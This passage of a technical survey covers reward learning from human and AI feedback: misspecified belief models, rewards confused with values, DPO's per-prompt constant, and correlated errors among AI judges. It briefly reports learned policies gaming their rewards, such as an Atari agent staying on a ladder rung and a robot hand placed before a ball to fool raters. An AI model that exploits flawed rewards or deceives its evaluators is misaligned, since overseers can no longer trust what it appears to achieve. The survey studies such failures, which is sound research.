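Lang and Forré then relax the requirement that the learner have an exact model of her beliefs. The learner can use a larger model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true one allows. For instance, if it's unclear whether she reacts to a program's length or to its number of comments, the larger model can include both. When her ratings are varied enough to leave no ambiguity in the larger model, any return function that explains them within that model is the right one.

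But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A model that allowed for any beliefs would cover every rater and rule out no reward function, much like the unrestricted planners of Armstrong and Mindermann. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which they hope already contain the features people care about. Their paper is theoretical, so it is unclear whether this would work.

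### Means taken for ends

The rater may also see everything and judge it correctly, while the learner misunderstands why she likes it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat vegetables for her health. In the second case, vegetables are an instrumental goal, a means to her terminal goal, health, which she wants for its own sake. An assistant should cook more vegetables if Alice likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

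The usual method of learning from comparisons assumes that Alice judges clips by partial return. If she also considers what is likely to happen after a clip ends, the method fails to distinguish reward from value. Suppose each clip shows a single move from the same starting state. Her preference then depends on the values of the states where the clips end, and the method treats those values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering all states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

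They use an example with three states, which we can think of as waiting, packing and being on holiday, to show how much harm this can do. A woman loves holidays and dislikes packing. Each holiday lasts a day, and she then waits 100 days on average before she can spend a day packing for the next one. A program that manages her time can move her to the next state or keep her in the current one.

| State | True reward per day | Value compared with waiting |
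|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Packing | −1 | 100 |
| Holiday | 103 | 102 |

A full cycle takes 102 days and earns 103 − 1 = 102, so the best plan earns 1 per day on average. Packing has a value of 100 because it saves her 100 days of waiting, each valued at that average of 1.

If the program treats value as reward, packing forever earns 100 per day and going on holidays earns about 2, so the program keeps her packing forever. Her true reward is then −1 per day, the worst possible result. The program makes the same choice even if it uses a mix of 97 percent reward and 3 percent value, because packing forever then earns 2.03 per day and going on holidays earns 1.03. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the program does the worst possible thing if the final goal is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough.

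Potential shaping with the same values would be harmless, because it would give the program a bonus for moving from waiting to packing, nothing for packing a second day, and a penalty for returning to waiting. The mistaken reward function is harmful because it gives the bonus again every day.

Something like this happened in a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect such failures where the best states are hard to revisit and merely useful ones are easy. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only their three-state example, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

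### How wrong can the observation model be?

In each of these cases the learner's observation model is right about most of the data. We would like to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate, aims to characterise exactly which errors in the model of a demonstrator are harmless, and notes that little research had addressed the question.

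In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give necessary and sufficient conditions for keeping the error in the inferred reward below a chosen threshold. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational woman has the option of jumping down the stairs, with an advantage of −10. With beta at 1, she should do this about once in 22,000 visits. Now suppose she also slips and falls down the stairs about once in 1,000 visits, and the learner's model doesn't include slips. The learner counts her falls as jumps and infers an advantage of about ln(0.001), or −6.9. It would infer nearly the same number if the true advantage were −1,000, so a model that is wrong about only one visit in 1,000 can underestimate the harm by any amount.

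The same slips would barely affect the learner's estimate for staying in L, which she does on 29 percent of her visits. A small error in the model matters most for rare and terrible actions, which are also the ones we most want a program to avoid.

Other errors do little damage. Suppose the learner correctly assumes that switching rooms gives a reward of 0, but thinks the woman's gamma is 0.99 instead of 0.9. It then infers rewards of about 0.05 for staying in L and 0.95 for staying in R, when the true rewards are 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate show that mild errors can badly distort the inferred reward, but in this example the distortion is small.

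### Errors a learner can allow for

Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what happened, a slightly wrong model of their beliefs makes the inferred returns only slightly wrong, provided that the correct model would leave no ambiguity in the returns. The bound on the error in the returns grows in proportion to the error in the belief model, but it also depends on how close the data come to leaving the returns ambiguous.

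Suppose again that the silent installation is worth 6, and that the learner knows doing nothing is worth 0 and can infer the value the user places on an empty log. If she thinks an empty log means success half the time, she values it at 3. A learner that estimates her belief at 45 percent infers that success is worth 3/0.45, or about 6.7. If she thinks it means success only 10 percent of the time, she values it at 0.6, and a learner that estimates her belief at 5 percent infers that success is worth 12. The learner's estimate is off by five percentage points in both cases, but the second error doubles the inferred value.

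A person's mistake can even be informative if the learner accounts for it. Lang and Forré recall a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people gave it good ratings because they thought it had succeeded. A learner that takes these ratings at face value learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If it instead accounts for what the raters believed, it learns that they want the ball grasped, even from clips in which the hand never grasped it.

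Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, apply similar reasoning to means and ends. Their learner fits two functions to a person's comparisons, one for the reward of each step and one for how much reward she expects after the clip ends. They assume that she judges a clip by the sum:

score = rewards in the clip + what she expects from its last state.

Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and the person comparing clips of it wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, close to the treasure. She will prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that interprets her choices as advantages and assumes she knows the layout would infer that she likes something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's learner can infer that she expects high future reward from the left edge but gets no reward there. It can separate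 reward from expectation by using her choices between clips of different lengths, since her view of a clip with no steps depends only on what she expects from that state.

They prove that this recovers a reward function that ranks all long-run outcomes as she does, even if her expectations are wrong. It also works if she ignores the future, in which case the expectations come out as zero. The proof assumes that her expectations come from a consistent picture of how the world works, in which the starting state stops mattering in the long run. Simulations with mistaken beliefs gave good results, but they don't show whether real people's expectations meet these assumptions.

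Lang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to model a rater's beliefs, using four small versions of their software examples. A learner that assumed the rater saw everything found the best policy in none of them, while one given her exact beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the data had left the answer ambiguous. In the fourth version, the learner given her beliefs still hid the errors. The rater was also simulated, so the conditions were more favourable than we could expect with a real person reading a real log.

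## Reward models for language models trained on human data

Language models simplify the problem in one way, because each episode ends after a single answer. The model receives a prompt x, which can include earlier turns of the conversation, and writes an answer y. The reward function r(x, y) assigns one number to each pair of prompt and answer. Since no state follows the answer, S′-redistribution disappears, and potential shaping only adds a constant c(x) for each prompt. This constant equals −Φ(x), because the potential at the end of the episode must be zero.

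### Comparisons within a prompt

Most reward models learn from people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to two answers with beta at 1:

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If we add any function c(x) of the prompt x to the rewards of both answers, it cancels and the predicted preference rates stay the same. These rates determine the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, so two reward functions that predict the same rates can differ only by such a function.

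| Prompt | Reward of better answer | Reward of worse answer | How often people prefer the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | −3 | −4 | 73% |

If answers with rewards above zero are good and those with rewards below zero are bad, only the first prompt has a good answer, even though the comparisons look the same for both prompts.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers then train a language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model they started with. They maximise the average reward minus lambda times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. (Many papers call this weight beta, which here already stands for how reliably a person picks the better option.) The best policy is

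π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/lambda) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both exp(r/lambda) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/lambda), so the policy stays the same. Suppose lambda is 1 and the reference model gives each of the two answers half the time. The trained model then gives the better answer 73 percent of the time on both prompts, including the one where both answers are bad.

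Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state both results. Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same comparisons and lead to the same trained policy. The ambiguity left by the comparisons is therefore harmless for this use. Rafailov and colleagues also solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = lambda × ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + lambda × ln Z(x).

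The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Their method, DPO, therefore needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model so that the log-probability ratios predict which answers people preferred.

The constant can still make it harder to reach the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can become unstable without a suitable baseline for each prompt, and that earlier researchers used the reward of a human-written answer as that baseline.

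Rescaling the rewards, however, changes the balance between reward and KL penalty, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. Doubling the first prompt's rewards to 4 and 2, for example, would raise the share of better answers from 73 to 88 percent. Comparisons determine the scale only if people are equally reliable on every prompt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose attention varies. If attention multiplies a rater's log odds, it acts like an unknown beta, and her comparisons determine only the product of her attention and the difference in reward.

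*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that one comparison between two distinct answers can't identify a prompt's scale, and most prompts in its training data had only one such pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ from answer to answer and proves that comparisons then can't determine both the average reward and the noise, although judgments of each answer against two fixed thresholds can determine both.

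### When the constant matters

For a model to refuse when it has no good answer, its reward needs a zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) sets this zero by letting people reject all the answers offered. The reward of an answer is then the log odds that people choose it over no answer, so an answer with a reward above zero is acceptable. In the paper's example, people would choose the best answer to the first prompt over no answer 88 percent of the time, but the best answer to the second only 5 percent.

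This outside option works like the economists' anchor action and has the same weakness. Rejection gets a reward of zero on every prompt, even though having no answer matters more to someone asking about chest pain than to someone asking for a limerick. The outside option can therefore show whether an answer is acceptable, but not how it compares with an answer to another prompt.

The constant also matters when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the median or minimum of several scores is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes the first model's score the minimum for each answer, so the first answer wins. Subtracting 10 instead makes the second model's score the minimum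 for each answer, so the second answer wins. Averaging picks the second answer in both cases, because the shift changes both answers' averages by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each training pair to sum to zero. This makes rewards comparable across models but not across prompts. Both prompts in the table would end up with rewards of about 0.5 and −0.5, so the rewards would no longer distinguish a prompt with a good answer from one without. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't need this penalty.

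Selecting training data is a third case, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers from a large collection is comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well reward models do this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each model's scores to select the top 30 percent of all answers to 378 prompts, with four answers per prompt. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. The answers selected using the six main reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

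The researchers then removed each model's per-prompt offset by subtracting its average score on other answers to the same prompt. This did not change the order of answers to any prompt, but all six models selected worse answers.

| Reward model | Trained on | Change in average rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | comparisons | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama) | comparisons | −0.26 |
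| Tulu 3 | comparisons | −0.15 |
| URM | ratings | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | −0.13 |
| DPA | ratings | −0.07 |

The models trained on comparisons also had useful offsets, even though their training objective leaves c(x) free. Presumably a network that learns to score vague or wrong answers low on one prompt does the same on others. The useful offsets come from how the network generalises, not from the data, so we can't count on them for unusual prompts.

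### What ratings add

A rating of a single answer constrains the constant. If people rate the answers to the first prompt 4 and 3, and the answers to the second 2 and 1, a reward model trained to predict the ratings has to learn that answers to the first prompt are rated higher. The usual squared error splits into two parts, one for differences within a prompt and one for the prompt's average. If a model predicts 1 and −1 for answers rated 4 and 2, the first part is zero because both gaps are 2. The second part is 9 because the average prediction is 0 and the average rating is 3.

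Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to measure what the averages contribute. They trained small reward models on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned from the correct prompt averages, another from averages shuffled between prompts, and a third only from differences within prompts. On new prompts, the larger model with correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the model without averages, and 0.11 points higher than those chosen by the model with shuffled averages. The model without averages correctly ordered slightly more pairs of answers within a prompt (76.1 against 75.3 percent). The usual test of a reward model is accuracy within prompts, so it would have favoured the model that was worse at selecting data.

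Comparing ratings across prompts requires raters to use the same scale for every prompt and the same scale as one another. If a strict rater gives the first prompt's two answers 3 and 2, and a generous rater gives the second prompt's answers 4 and 3, the reward model learns to score the second prompt's answers higher, even if they are no better. Subtracting each rater's average corrects this only if the raters saw equally good answers on average. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality.

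Raters differ a lot in how they score the same answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had four people rate each of 1,000 answers from 1 to 7. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. Some of this must be real disagreement about the answers, but a learner with one rating per answer cannot separate that from differences in how raters use the scale.

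Some developers have avoided the problem by discarding the absolute level of the scores. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), annotators scored the answers, and the developers formed comparison pairs from the scores. This removes the effect of a rater's generosity if the same person scored both answers, but it also removes the information about c(x).

Asking people to compare answers to different prompts can also identify the constant. With the rewards in the example, they should prefer the worse answer to the first prompt over the better answer to the second 98 percent of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains that this works if a single reward function covers all prompts and people's comparisons follow it. That seems plausible for two wordings of the same question, but it is less clear what someone means by preferring a mediocre sonnet to a good explanation of tax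 law.

### The same answers rated and ranked

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree. A small language model wrote five answers to each instruction. People rated answers one at a time, and people also chose between pairs of answers or called the pair equal. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer in each pair had the higher rating.

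| Result for a pair of answers | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the ratings give a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the direct comparison gives a tie | 17.5% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct comparisons agree on only about 41 percent of pairs, which the paper calls an inconsistency problem. But most of the disagreements involve a tie, and ties are common when people have only seven numbers to choose from. People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. In a separate check in the paper, one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and direct comparisons in the table agree about 63 percent of the time, so the mismatch between the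 methods seems about as large as the ordinary disagreement between people.

Some evidence suggests that the choice between ratings and comparisons affects more than noise. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by a language model because they had too little human data. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and measured how often the picked answers beat those of a reference model. When people judged by direct comparison, the ratings-based model improved the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-based model by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. Because the second gap is much smaller than the first, this is stronger evidence that the evaluation method changes the result than that each method favours models trained on its own kind of feedback.

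### Is order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that rankings are not enough to choose between language models, because one model may do better than another on some prompts and worse on others.

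In their example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, while model B has slightly better style on two others, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only which answer is better on each prompt can always find the model a developer prefers. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers supply the same data, so any algorithm makes the same choice for both and is wrong for one of them.

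The missing information is how large a difference in reward between answers to one prompt is compared with a difference on another prompt. Knowing c(x) would not help to compare models. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt never changes which model is preferred, since every model has to answer the same prompts.

In theory, the Bradley-Terry model could estimate how much better one response is than another from how often people choose the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake nearly 100 percent of the time, and would do the same with dangerous medical advice. The frequency depends on how easy the choice is, so it doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so they don't provide these frequencies.

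In practice, training involves such trade-offs, which a model that could improve on every prompt at once wouldn't face. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during one DPO run and found that 27 percent had a higher loss than at the start.

One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them about 6 to 10 percent longer than simple comparisons. One labeller's amount was 6.34 (after rescaling) for replacing an error message with a list of data structures, while the amount for a pair of acceptable explanations of "nuclear family" was 0.13. A reward model or language model is then trained to match the amounts, so that a difference of 5 counts as much as five differences of 1.

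The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts picked the preferred model 91.7 percent of the time.

The results of full training on the human data were more modest.

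| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This is roughly what we would expect if the amounts moved effort from style to substance. However, the gains are small, and both models almost always lost to GPT-4.

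Measuring preferences in money also doesn't put different people on a common scale. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall. If a labeller got only trivial pairs, this would inflate her amounts. The method makes one person's answers comparable across prompts, which may be what a single developer needs most, but its comparisons between people rest on a convention.

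### Reading a reward from written answers

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote before they collect comparisons. These answers are demonstrations, and the formula from DPO seems to let us recover the writers' reward function from them. The reward for an answer would be lambda times the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability for that answer to the reference model's.

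Suppose the reference model uses British spelling half the time, and the fine-tuned model uses it 90 percent of the time. With lambda at 1, the formula gives British spelling a reward of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and American spelling a reward of ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, a difference of 2.2. If the developer hired the writers in London, this difference reflects where they learned to spell. It also depends on the reference model, and would be only 0.8 if that model used British spelling 80 percent of the time.

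The formula is valid when the fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward with this KL penalty. DPO aims to produce such a policy from people's comparisons. Fine-tuning on written answers instead trains the model to match how often the writers give each answer. To read the ratio as the writers' reward, we have to assume that they write as if they took the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplied it by an exponential function of the answer's reward. We also have to assume that lambda is positive, because a negative lambda would fit the same answers with every reward's sign reversed.

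The formula always returns a reward function, whatever the writers did. If a fine-tuned model gives nonzero probability to the same answers as the reference model, it is the best policy for the reward defined by the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. This is similar to the greedy pair, where a person wants whatever she does. If half the writers share a misconception, their mistake appears in the reward as a preference.

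### Learning from correct answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume much less about how people write. In the simplest version, every answer is either correct or incorrect, and the writers always give a correct one, chosen however they like. The learner knows a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It has to answer new questions correctly, so it can use either spelling of a word if both are correct.

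Imitating the people who write demonstrations can fail even when all their answers are correct. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions for a set of yes-or-no questions. Under the strict one, only "no" is correct, and under the lenient one, both answers are. The writers always answer "no", which fits both. A learner considers every policy that is always correct under at least one candidate, and picks one that makes the writers' answers most likely. It will answer "no" to the questions it has seen, but it may answer "yes" to a new question because the lenient candidate allows it. That answer is wrong if the strict candidate is the true reward function. More demonstrations don't solve this as long as most questions remain unseen.

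Joshi and colleagues' learner gives each candidate a starting weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the candidates that accept each possible answer, then gives the answer with the highest total. It is then shown a writer's answer, but is not told whether its own was correct. It drops every candidate that rejects the writer's answer, and doubles the weight of those that accept the writer's answer but reject the learner's.

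The doubling limits the number of mistakes, though it looks odd because the learner's answer may have been correct. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the writer's, so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never grows. The true reward function is never dropped, and its weight doubles with each mistake, so after k mistakes its weight is 2ᵏ, which can't exceed the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

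The bound is weaker for realistic reward functions. If the candidates are all possible settings of a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the bound allows up to 32 billion mistakes, and nobody could store a weight for each candidate. The version for imperfect writers guarantees only performance close to theirs, given enough data.

Joshi and colleagues don't aim to recover the reward function, and their learner often can't. In the yes-or-no example, it answers "no" every time and is always right, but it never learns whether "yes" would also have been acceptable. That would matter if someone used the learned reward function to grade other people's answers.

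## Reward models trained on ratings by AI judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model to rate answers instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the basic formats. The AI judge either scores a single answer or compares two, picking the better one or declaring a tie. Developers can also give it a rubric, which lists what to look for. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, judges score answers from 0 to 100 for correctness, relevance, clarity and so on, using a description of each band of scores.

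Training then works much as it does with human data. Developers can fit a reward model to the judge's scores or choices, apply DPO to the choices, or use the scores directly as the reward. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that developers also use judges to filter synthetic training data.

With unlimited ratings, a reward model trained on scores learns the judge's average score for each answer. If the judge scores a confident wrong answer 7 on average and a hesitant correct one 6, a reward model that fits the scores perfectly will rank the wrong answer higher. The model can therefore learn what people want from the ratings only if the answers the judge scores highly are ones people would consider good.

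### What supports the scores

A language model learns what high scores mean from text written by people, and usually from human feedback, so it is unlikely to reverse the scale completely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The three models picked the better answer in 91 to 93 percent of pairs. A reversed judge would have picked it in about 8 percent, so checking a few pairs would be enough to detect a reversal.

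Human-checked items can also show how closely the scores follow human judgment. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between three AI judges and the consensus of two human annotators on whether database entries refer to the same thing. Among the pairs that really matched, however, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41 when the prompt revealed the label, so the judges may partly have followed the label. Another possible reason given in the paper is that people scored all these pairs high, which left little variation to predict.

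For some tasks, a program can replace human checkers by running the code or comparing the final number. But a judge may do well on these tasks and worse on others. Hossain and colleagues' three judges averaged 92 percent on RewardBench but only 71 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences collected for safety training. People disagree more about such preferences, which may explain part of the drop.

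AI judges have some advantages over human raters. They can rate every answer in a training run, and they can rate the same pair in both orders or in several versions, which would be too tedious for a person. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise comparisons push human raters as well as AI judges towards superficial traits such as verbosity and tone.

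### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose three judges compare pairs of answers, and each independently picks the longer answer 90 percent of the time. The longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs, so each judge is right on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent of pairs.

Any two of these judges agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of pairs. The earlier calculation for three raters with independent errors then gives each judge an accuracy of 90 percent, which is how accurately the judges track length.

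| | If errors were independent | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97% | 59% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 60% |

Adding more judges of this kind would raise the majority's accuracy to no more than 60 percent. If the longer answer were better in only 40 percent of pairs, the votes would look the same, but each judge would be right 42 percent of the time and adding judges would make the majority less accurate.

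Real judges share errors too, though usually less starkly. One way to measure this is to mark each judge's errors on items with known answers, calculate the average correlation between judges' errors, and convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation).

In the example, the correlation is 0.63, so the three judges count as about 1.3 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues applied this formula to several panels, as did Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which used judges from seven model families. Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people.

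| Panel | Test | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli's nine judges | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The effective number doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right. The three frontier judges' majority vote was right 93 percent of the time on RewardBench but 68 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, slightly less often than the average single judge there. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed.

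Some items are simply harder than others, which would make errors coincide even among judges with nothing in common. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent judges. (Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss what makes an item hard for a model.)

Choosing judges from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Among the frontier judges on RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 across providers and 0.40 within one provider. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors, although models from the same developer also clearly shared more.

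A detailed rubric doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal readings of the rubric, or conventions the rubric left out.

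### Separating quality from a shared bias

If length affects some judges' scores more than others', the pattern of correlations between judges contains more information than their overall agreement. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to split the scores into hidden factors, one for quality and the others for confounders such as length. Under the paper's assumptions, the scores determine how strongly each judge responds to each factor, but not the sign or which factor is which.

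Zhao and colleagues call the remaining step symmetry breaking. By default, CARE treats the strongest shared factor as quality. In the example with three judges, the only shared factor is length, so CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default seems doubtful.

The default worked well on most of their tests. Some version of CARE was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. In judging which PKU-SafeRLHF answer is better, CARE was 77.9 percent accurate, a simple majority vote was 70.1 percent accurate, and the method of Dawid and Skene, which assumes independent errors, was only 55.1 percent accurate. So estimating each judge's reliability can be much less accurate than counting votes if the judges' errors aren't independent.

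Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why comparisons alone can't separate quality from a taste for length. They model the log odds that a judge picks answer a over answer b as

quality(a) − quality(b) + c × [length(a) − length(b)] + position bias,

where c is the strength of the length bias. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 2 and a long one a quality of 1, and the judge adds 2 points for length. It picks the long answer 73 percent of the time. It would do the same if the long answer had a quality of 3 and the judge had no length bias. In general, we can add any number to the quality of every long answer and subtract it from c, and every predicted choice stays the same.

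Xu and colleagues confirmed this with verdicts from real judges. In 48 sets of comparisons, the verdicts gave no information about c, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Methods described as removing length bias without outside information therefore rely on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. On SummEval, a set of summaries where people tend to prefer the longer ones, the method found 52 percent of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43 percent after correcting for it.

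One remedy is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The quality terms cancel, so we can recover c from the judge's preference. This assumes that the elaboration adds nothing of value, which is safe for the empty phrases that Xu and colleagues added but not for a worked example, which a reader might need.

Human labels don't solve the problem if the people share the AI judges' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) models each score, human or AI, as the sum of quality, a shared bias and an individual error. If the bias affects everyone equally, the method counts it as quality. If it affects people and judges differently, two judges and two human reference sets are enough to estimate how biased each reference set is, as long as there is only one shared bias. Both real panels Sunkavalli tested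 failed a preliminary check of this model, so there is no evidence yet that the method works outside simulations.

### How many human labels it takes

A few labels would identify the three judges that track length. Starting from even odds, we need about 13 checked pairs on average to be 99 percent sure that a judge is right 58 percent of the time rather than 90. We need about 90 pairs to be as sure that the figure is 58 percent rather than 42, which is the distinction that determines the sign.

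Xu and colleagues used labels to decide whether to correct a judge's scores for length. Their rule applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 10 or more labels, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number of labels. But it applied helpful corrections only 34 percent of the time with 10 labels and 59 percent with 40.

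*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labels to turn the votes of a whole panel of judges into probabilities. On RewardBench, a panel of 104 judges reached a chosen level of accuracy in these probabilities with 75 labels, while the five best judges alone needed more than 300. The large panel can use even a judge who is usually wrong, because the labels show that its votes should count in reverse. On another benchmark, the panel's votes picked the right answer 74 percent of the time before calibration, yet the calibrated probabilities assigned the right answer a probability of about 98 percent on average. Calibration alone seems unlikely to explain this increase, so the label counts may not carry over to other settings.

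*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that the number of labels also limits how complicated a rule for combining judges can be. Ten judges that vote yes or no can produce 1,024 patterns of votes, and a few hundred labels are too few to estimate how reliable each pattern is.

Labeling randomly chosen pairs of answers is inefficient when a judge's bias rarely changes which answer it prefers. If the longer answer were better in 98 percent of pairs, only about one labeled pair in 50 would show whether the judge favors length or quality. Training on the judge's scores could still produce long, bad answers. It makes more sense to label pairs in which the longer answer is worse. LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following answers, includes such pairs. In one part of the benchmark, people preferred the longer answer in 13 percent of pairs, while GPT-4o-mini preferred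 it in 40 percent. A correction fitted to human labels raised the judge's agreement with people from 58 to 86 percent.

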